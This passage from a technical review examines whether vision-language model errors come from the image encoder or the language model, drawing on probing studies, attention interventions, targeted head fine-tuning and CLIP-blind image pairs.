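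The language model recovered some of this difference. Its best image vectors scored 54.6 on the same segmentation test. On matching object parts, they scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 after the projector and 41.6 for the original SigLIP. The language model's layers evidently made the information that survived the projector easier to read. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues report the best result from any attention head in any layer.

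Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled parts of self-attention in three CLIP-based systems. When this left the visual tokens with less context, the language model could largely compensate. So a probe score on the encoder, whether good or poor, doesn't establish whether the full system will succeed.

Liu and colleagues also report that in 33.3 per cent of art-style questions, the language model held the correct visual information but did not use it in its answer. This figure needs a chance baseline, because the questions have two options and a readout that guessed at random would be right on half of the questions the model gets wrong. If the model were wrong half of the time, random guessing would make the model appear to hold a correct answer it did not use in 25 per cent of all questions.

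### How many errors have the evidence behind them

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often a model answers wrongly despite having sufficient visual evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. At each layer of the language model, their attribute probe uses the model's output matrix to convert the image tokens inside the object's box into a ranking of words. It then checks whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above the alternatives. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself.

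This design answers two of the objections. The tokens come from inside the language model, so the evidence is still present after the projector. The ranking uses the model's own output matrix, so the attribute evidence is at least close to a format the model can turn into words. But the probe still receives the object's location and learns from labelled examples.

The probes detected the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. No probe is perfect, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with evidence present, and let $M=0$ mean that the probe finds none. Counting only errors, the probe's negative results include at least those where the evidence is absent:

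$$P(M=0)\ \ge\ (1-\mu)\,P(M=0\mid\text{absent})\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M=0\mid\text{absent})}$$

The last probability cannot be observed, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead used the probe's rate of negative results after they added noise to the object. For LLaVA, the probe did not find the evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors. With noise, its rate of negative results was about 69 per cent, which gives the reported lower bound of $1-0.156/0.693=77.5$ per cent. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0 per cent.

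The bound is valid only if the probe gives a negative result at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is noisy. This could fail if the probe relies on what objects usually look like. For example, if the encoder has recognised a fire engine but lost its colour, the probe might still output "red", whereas noise could hide the fire engine too and remove that clue. The substitute rate and the lower bound would then both be too high. Questions about objects with unusual colours would be a good check.

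Veikherman and colleagues also increased the language model's attention to the object's box. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, although errors about objects that are easy to probe may also be easier to correct for other reasons, such as the objects' size. About three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so attention to the wrong place is at most part of the problem.

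### Training the reader and leaving the encoder alone

If a probe learned the task from examples and the language model did not, the obvious next step is to train the language model too. Fu and colleagues first trained only a few extra vectors in front of the prompt, using 1,000 examples per task, but this helped little. They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable parameters. Training the language model helped the most on most tasks. It also brought the distribution of answer letters the models chose closer to that of the correct answers. For matching object parts, the distance between these distributions fell from 0.337 to 0.078, while training either of the other components did not reduce it.

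This is good evidence that a better reader can extract more from the same vectors, but weaker evidence that the reader was the only component at fault. Changing the encoder can't train the language model to connect a comparison with a letter. And in systems that encode two images separately, the encoder can't compare them.

Zhaoning Zhang tested a much narrower repair. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang identified 32 attention heads in the language model that let tokens of the second image attend to the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on copied shapes and 32 on matching physical points, but by only 2 on matching object parts. The model evidently used these heads for the first two tasks but hardly at all for the third.

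Zhang then used 2,000 questions about matching object parts to train the components of these heads that determine where they attend. For InternVL3.5-8B, the equivalent set has 16 heads. The table compares this method with training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and with adding a similar number of trainable parameters across all layers.

| Model | Before | Selected heads | Random heads | All layers |
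|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 79.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.4% | 60.5% | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Zhang trained the selected heads but left the encoder unchanged, so the encoder's vectors must already have contained enough information for these higher scores. Qwen's accuracy at matching physical points also rose from 78.2 to 93.4 per cent without further training. These results largely answer the objection that the probe used information the language model could not, since the model could use it after training.

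The case for these particular heads is weaker, because random heads produced most of the same gain. Zhang found better evidence for their role by copying their attention patterns from the Qwen model trained across all layers into the original model. This recovered 35 to 51 per cent of the gain in three training runs, while copying random heads' patterns recovered almost nothing. The selected heads therefore seem to be one important route to the gain among several. Training them also lowered InternVL3.5's accuracy on copied shapes from 52.6 to 36.6 per cent.

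Training has not closed every gap. In the chart study, fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised average accuracy from 54–67 per cent to 78–86 per cent. The study suggests that the remaining errors point to fundamental limits of the architecture, but other training data or a different training procedure might still help. *DepthLM* gives a reason for caution about such limits, since it reports that ordinary vision-language models can learn to estimate distances in metres accurately from text answers alone, without a special output module. The main obstacles were indicating which pixel the question was about and handling different cameras. Many probes avoid the first obstacle because they are given the location directly.

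Some fixes require no training. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used attention in the deeper layers to find the regions with relevant evidence, then masked the image to highlight them. This improved accuracy in several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL. Unlike the attention boost in *Encoded but Unused*, this method doesn't need someone to draw a box around the object.

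### When the encoder is part of the problem

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) first made the opposing case in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP embeds almost alike, and used them to build the MMVP benchmark. If an encoder gave both images exactly the same vectors, no language model could tell them apart, however it was trained. They proposed combining CLIP with another encoder.

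Almost alike is not the same as identical, however. Suppose two images of a dog, one facing left and one facing right, have the vectors

$$(0.987,\ 0.16)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0.987,\ -0.16)$$

CLIP-blind pairs are images that CLIP scores as very similar despite clear visual differences. They show that CLIP's similarity score gives little weight to certain differences, but the image vectors may still encode them. Two vectors can have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 even when a linear probe that reads a single entry separates them perfectly. Language models also usually receive CLIP's patch tokens instead of its pooled image vector, so probes on the patch tokens would have to fail as well to suggest that the information is missing.

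These pairs may still cause difficulties. A small difference that a trained probe can amplify may be too small for a language model that has not learned to detect it. An encoder that made the difference larger would then help, so there can be good reason to change the encoder even when probes show that the current one retains the information.

Comparisons of encoders inside vision-language models suggest that the choice of encoder matters. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, DINO and MAE encoders filled most of the lowest places, which is hard to explain if the language model is the only bottleneck. But Fu and colleagues caution against treating such rankings as a measure of what the encoders contain. Even a much better encoder makes no difference if the language model can't do the task. In the systems they tested, replacing CLIP with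 DINOv2 raised the readout's accuracy at matching physical points from 53.2 to 81.9 per cent, while the full model's accuracy went from 18.1 to 17.0.

A fair comparison would therefore train the same language model on the task with each of several frozen encoders. If every system reached the same accuracy, the original encoder was probably good enough and the language model needed the training. If large differences remained, the encoders would differ in what this kind of language model can learn to extract from them, which is what someone choosing an encoder needs to know.
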